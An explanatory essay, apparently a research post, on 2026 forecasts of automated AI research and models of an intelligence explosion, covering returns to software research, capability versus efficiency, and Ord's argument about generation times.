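The forecasts changed several times in 2026. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

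The August update supplemented METR's time horizons with other methods, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. One method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled their speed, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months. He expected an automated coder to correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Raising the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

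The AI Futures Project also made takeoff in the model slower. The earlier version applied software improvements immediately, but a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from most of them. Halstead also adjusted for delays that no model includes by setting a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

On 5 November, METR published its estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They now consider a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher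 before 2029.

The definition of "superhuman AI researcher" has become less demanding since AI 2027. It originally required 30 times as many AI workers as human staff, each working 30 times as fast. It now means roughly that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Part of the apparent agreement with the 2025 forecast therefore comes from the weaker definition.

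The new forecast is also a large change to base on one report. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations is February 2027. But if the model is wrong, the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date became later.

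They compared this with several simpler methods. Extrapolating recent progress in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating how much work Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Using employees' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. These methods provide some independent support because not all of them depend on METR's report. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, as METR guessed, the low end implies that AI makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

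Other observers disagree about how much to change their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Naam argues that the gap between such forecasts and real research is growing. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's data had predicted.

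Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence. A laboratory could provide some by recording how much progress its AI makes per agent-workday at each level of ability. That would show whether the multipliers are rising as the forecasts assume, but not how much research remains.

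## How the conversion rate changes while the AI improves itself

During a takeoff the AI keeps changing, so the conversion rate from AI-years to human work-years changes too. The first AI's years therefore can't be added directly to the last one's, just as 1950 dollars can't be added to 2026 dollars without adjusting for inflation.

### A model with invented numbers

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from data. Suppose an AI at level N does N human work-years of research in each AI-year, so level 1 is as productive as a human researcher and level 10 is ten times as productive. Suppose also that reaching level N takes a total of N^k human work-years. The exponent k sets how quickly progress gets harder.

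Going from level 1 to level 10 takes 10^k − 1 human work-years. To count the AI-years, we can divide the climb into small steps:

1. Raising the level from N by a small amount dN takes k × N^(k − 1) × dN human work-years.
2. An AI at level N does N human work-years per AI-year, so the step takes k × N^(k − 2) × dN AI-years.
3. Adding up the steps from 1 to 10 gives k × (10^(k − 1) − 1) ÷ (k − 1) AI-years, or ln 10, about 2.3, if k is 1.

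| k | Human work-years | AI-years | Average human work-years per AI-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 99 | 18 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 999 | 148.5 | 6.7 |

When k is 2, the first AI-year produces 1.25 human work-years of research and the eighteenth produces 9.75. A forecaster who used the first AI's conversion rate throughout would expect the interval from human-level to superhuman AI to last 99 AI-years, and one who used the last AI's rate would expect 9.9. The average rate can't be reused for another forecast either, because it depends on k. When progress gets harder more quickly, the later and better AIs do a larger share of the work.

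Step 2 also shows how fast the AI improves:

levels gained per AI-year = N^(2 − k) ÷ k

For a single copy running at human speed, an AI-year is a calendar year, so this is also the growth rate over time.

- If k is below 1, growth is explosive. When k is 0.5, the AI reaches level 10 after about eight months and would pass every finite level within a year.
- If k is 1, growth is exponential, and the level rises about 2.7-fold each year.
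- If k is between 1 and 2, growth is slower than exponential, though the AI still gains more levels each year than the year before.
- If k is 2, the AI gains half a level every year. This is Naam's square law, with each AI building on its predecessor's work.
- If k is above 2, the gains shrink. When k is 3, the AI gains a third of a level a year at level 1 but only a thirtieth at level 10.

Running the AI faster changes none of the numbers in the table. If k is 2 and the AI thinks ten times as fast as a person, it reaches level 10 in 1.8 calendar years instead of 18, but the climb still takes 18 AI-years and 99 human work-years. The same is true if the speed changes along the way. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person for the first nine AI-years and a hundred times as fast for the other nine would finish in just under a year. (This leaves out the time it spends waiting for experiments.)

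### Models in which the AI gets cheaper

In most published models of a takeoff, better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and the models don't include levels of ability. Eth and Davidson begin with a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers. Those two researchers also write one paper a month each, and their papers eventually make it possible to run four.

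Each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the one before. If it takes three times as many, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, which take 2, 3 and 4.5 months to write, so progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as many, they need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. An infinite number of doublings would then fit into eight months. The following results continue the example to ten doublings, when 1,024 researchers fit on the chips.

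| Papers needed, relative to the previous doubling | Total papers | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 227 | 7.5 |
| 2 times | 2,046 | 20 |
| 3 times | 59,048 | 227 |

Every researcher writes one paper a month throughout the example, so the number of papers equals the number of AI-months. The conversion rate stays constant because the number of AIs grows but their capability doesn't. Eth and Davidson point out that the example leaves out improvements in capability.

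The returns to software research, r, reflect the balance between research labour growing and ideas becoming harder to find. r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Researchers can estimate r from history, before AI does any of the research. According to Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the model predicts an explosion if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

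### The equation and its condition

The standard equation comes from growth economics. In its simplest form, it is

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β), where L = C × A

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, C is the computing power that runs AI researchers, and L is the amount of AI labour. The parallelisation penalty λ is the same exponent as before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. Substituting C × A for L gives

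rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Doubling the efficiency doubles the labour, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. But it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. The percentage growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ ÷ β is r. If λ is 1 and β equals k, the equation is the same as the one in the illustration, apart from constants.

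Experiments also need computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, allows for this by giving labour a further exponent α, which changes the condition to λ × α > β. Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. λ × α is therefore 0.3, and the condition narrowly holds. With these values r is 1.2, and each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before.

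Their estimate of r starts from research on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then adjust this estimate in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as extra copies | 2.8 |
| Include improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
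| Allow for computing for experiments no longer growing | 3 |
| Allow for researchers no longer getting larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

They put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson had earlier guessed 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with a fixed stock of hardware. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

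The increase from 1.4 to 2.8 assumes a conversion rate between AI quality and quantity, which Davidson and Houlden estimate by asking how many extra copies would speed up research as much as a better model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency and using the gain to build a more capable model is as good as about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies. Studies of human productivity suggested 2.5 doublings, and Davidson and Houlden settled on 2.

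Without this step, their final estimate would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down. They also made a separate estimate that counts only efficiency, which gave an r of 1 to 2, and concluded that acceleration was still fairly likely. But that estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in the same proportions. In their median case, acceleration depends on how many ordinary copies a better AI is worth, and this number may not exist for the hardest problems.

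Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values. It gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in a single year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They assumed that computing power stays constant and that software stops improving after a gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

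### The conversion rate can fall

The conversion rate rises from 1 to 10 in the illustration but falls in Davidson and Houlden's model. They assume that the first fully automated laboratory has 900 times as much labour as its human staff, as in AI 2027, but their median guess is that software progress becomes only eight times as fast. An AI-year is then worth 8 ÷ 900, or about 0.009, human work-years, which is about 18 hours of work.

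Suppose better software then increases AI labour a thousandfold, entirely through extra copies. With their median values, research speeds up by a factor of 1,000^0.3, or about eight. Progress is now 64 times as fast as it would be with the human staff, but the AI labour is 900,000 times as large. Each copy is as capable as before, but crowding and a shortage of computing power for experiments have reduced what it adds, so an AI-year is now worth less than ten minutes of a human researcher's time.

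If the AI gets better as well as more numerous, the two changes push the conversion rate in opposite directions, so a forecaster can't tell whether the rate will rise or fall without knowing how the laboratory uses its improvements.

### An explosion of labour

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord objected that models of this kind don't describe an intelligence explosion. If A measures efficiency and labour is computing power times efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, without anything becoming more intelligent.

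The distinction is easy to miss because the same equation describes both. In the illustration with k equal to 2, suppose we start with one AI running at human speed. In one version the AI becomes ten times as good, while in the other it needs a tenth of the computing power, so ten copies fit on the same chips. We assume that no copy becomes less productive because the others are working too.

| | The AI gets ten times better | The AI gets ten times cheaper |
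|---|---|---|
| Human work-years | 99 | 99 |
| Calendar years | 18 | 18 |
| AI-years | 18 | 99 |
| Conversion rate at the end | 10 | 1 |

The pace of research alone doesn't distinguish the two versions. The number of AI-years differs more than fivefold, because ten copies accumulate ten AI-years in the time that one better copy accumulates one. The laboratory also ends up with an AI that may be able to do things no human researcher can in the first version, but with ten researchers of the kind it started with in the second.

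Economists avoid a similar confusion by quoting prices in the dollars of a particular year. A forecaster could likewise measure all the work in years of the first AI's work. Both versions then take 99 AI-years, but the forecaster has to know how productive every later AI is compared with the first.

Ord regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. This seems right for an AI that can already do all of the research. But he warns that unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI that surpasses people at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks that can be checked automatically, and performance may level off on other tasks.

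Writing outside these models also describes better AI as more labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop as AI systems expanding an "effective R&D workforce" as they get better and faster at research. This wording is natural if the only question is how fast research goes, but it treats an increase in the quality of labour as an increase in its quantity.

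*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. According to Tadepalli, the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

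The tasks are complements, so even with unlimited AI labour, research can go at most

(1 − capability)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

times as fast as the human researchers would go alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about six times, and if it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Greater efficiency brings research closer to the limit, and greater capability raises it.

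An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Tadepalli calculates an r of 3.45 for capability, based largely on the growth of METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above 1, but the uncertainty is so large that an explosion happens in only 49% of his simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

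Efficiency might thus be the weaker part, even though it is the one the older models describe. The capability figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends on an assumption about how common very long tasks are, and because a task that takes a person several months may be hard for reasons other than its length.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When r is above 1, the standard equation predicts that AI will become infinitely efficient on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. As far as Ord knows, nobody expects it to happen literally. The prediction is a sign that the model will fail before that date, but the model may still describe the years leading up to it.

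Ord showed that growth can be faster than exponential without any such date. The standard equation rules this out only because it raises A to a fixed power. Suppose instead that

rate of improvement in A = A × ln A

If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. With A² on the right-hand side, A would become infinite after half a unit of time.

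An equation with a logarithm could describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from each other's work. Ord admits that this is a narrow possibility, since crowding or ideas becoming harder to find could easily slow growth further. His stronger argument is based on the time it takes to build each new AI.

### The time round the loop

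The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made all the researchers more productive. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new AI before it benefits from its discoveries. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

If every generation takes at least a week, only a finite number fit into a year, so the AI's ability stays finite even if each generation multiplies it by an enormous factor. A singularity therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, described a case where this would happen. If AIs design faster chips and run on them, the first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, with infinitely many doublings after four years.

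Ord proved that growth reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little:

- If generation n takes 1/n years and each one multiplies ability by 2 to the power of the current ability, growth is almost unimaginably fast, but there is no singularity.
- If generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability, there is a singularity, because these slightly shorter times have a finite total.

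In Eth and Davidson's example, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months if papers get one and a half times as hard with each doubling of efficiency. If each doubling also requires a new training run and takes at least half a month, the first five doublings are unaffected. Each later doubling takes half a month, so growth becomes exponential. Efficiency has then risen 256-fold after eight months and about 65,000-fold after a year.

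The singularity has disappeared, but that would hardly reassure anyone who had to respond within the year. If the first AI in the example was as good as a human researcher, the laboratory would have the labour of 65,000 researchers on the same hardware by the end of the year.

A minimum generation time also changes how much human work an AI-year represents. In the sixteenth generation of this example, 32,768 researchers log 16,384 AI-months in half a month, but the next doubling takes only 876 AI-months of research. The other 95% of their time is spare unless they can use it to make a larger improvement. A forecaster who counted AI-months would see the labour for each doubling rise steeply, while the human work needed rose by only half each time.

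Ord expects progress during a takeoff to be exponential at first, at a human pace. As AI does more of the research, generations would get shorter and growth would be faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a machine's pace, and then level off as the AI approaches some limit. He thinks generation times vary widely, from seconds for changes to the software around a model to decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest kinds of improvement change only a small part of the AI, so he expects them to run out quickly.

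The earlier models partly address this objection. Eth and Davidson noted that a laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could train an AI with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Davidson and Houlden added this to their model by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of software. The probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. But this version has no minimum training time, so it shows only that using efficiency gains to shorten training makes little difference if training can keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts.

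Generation time matters even more in models that include the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra money pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Some of the extra money would have to go to factories and construction sites, where a generation lasts much longer than a training run.

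### What a laboratory could measure

In the standard model, a laboratory only needs to find out whether r is above 1. In Tadepalli's model, the same condition produces both self-sustaining acceleration and growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues define the two separately and reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the latter. By that definition, a laboratory's progress could keep accelerating for years without an intelligence explosion.

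Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because the answer depends on what happens later. Suppose an AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the AI would improve about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinitely capable. A forecaster using the standard equation might still mistake the first three months for the start of a singularity. A measured r above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but laboratories can measure r only roughly, and when r is close to 1, a small error changes the prediction completely.

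He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training by reinforcement learning. A company can read these calendar times from its own records without deciding how much an AI-year is worth. They would show how much faster the company could go. A takeoff can be dangerous without a singularity, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.
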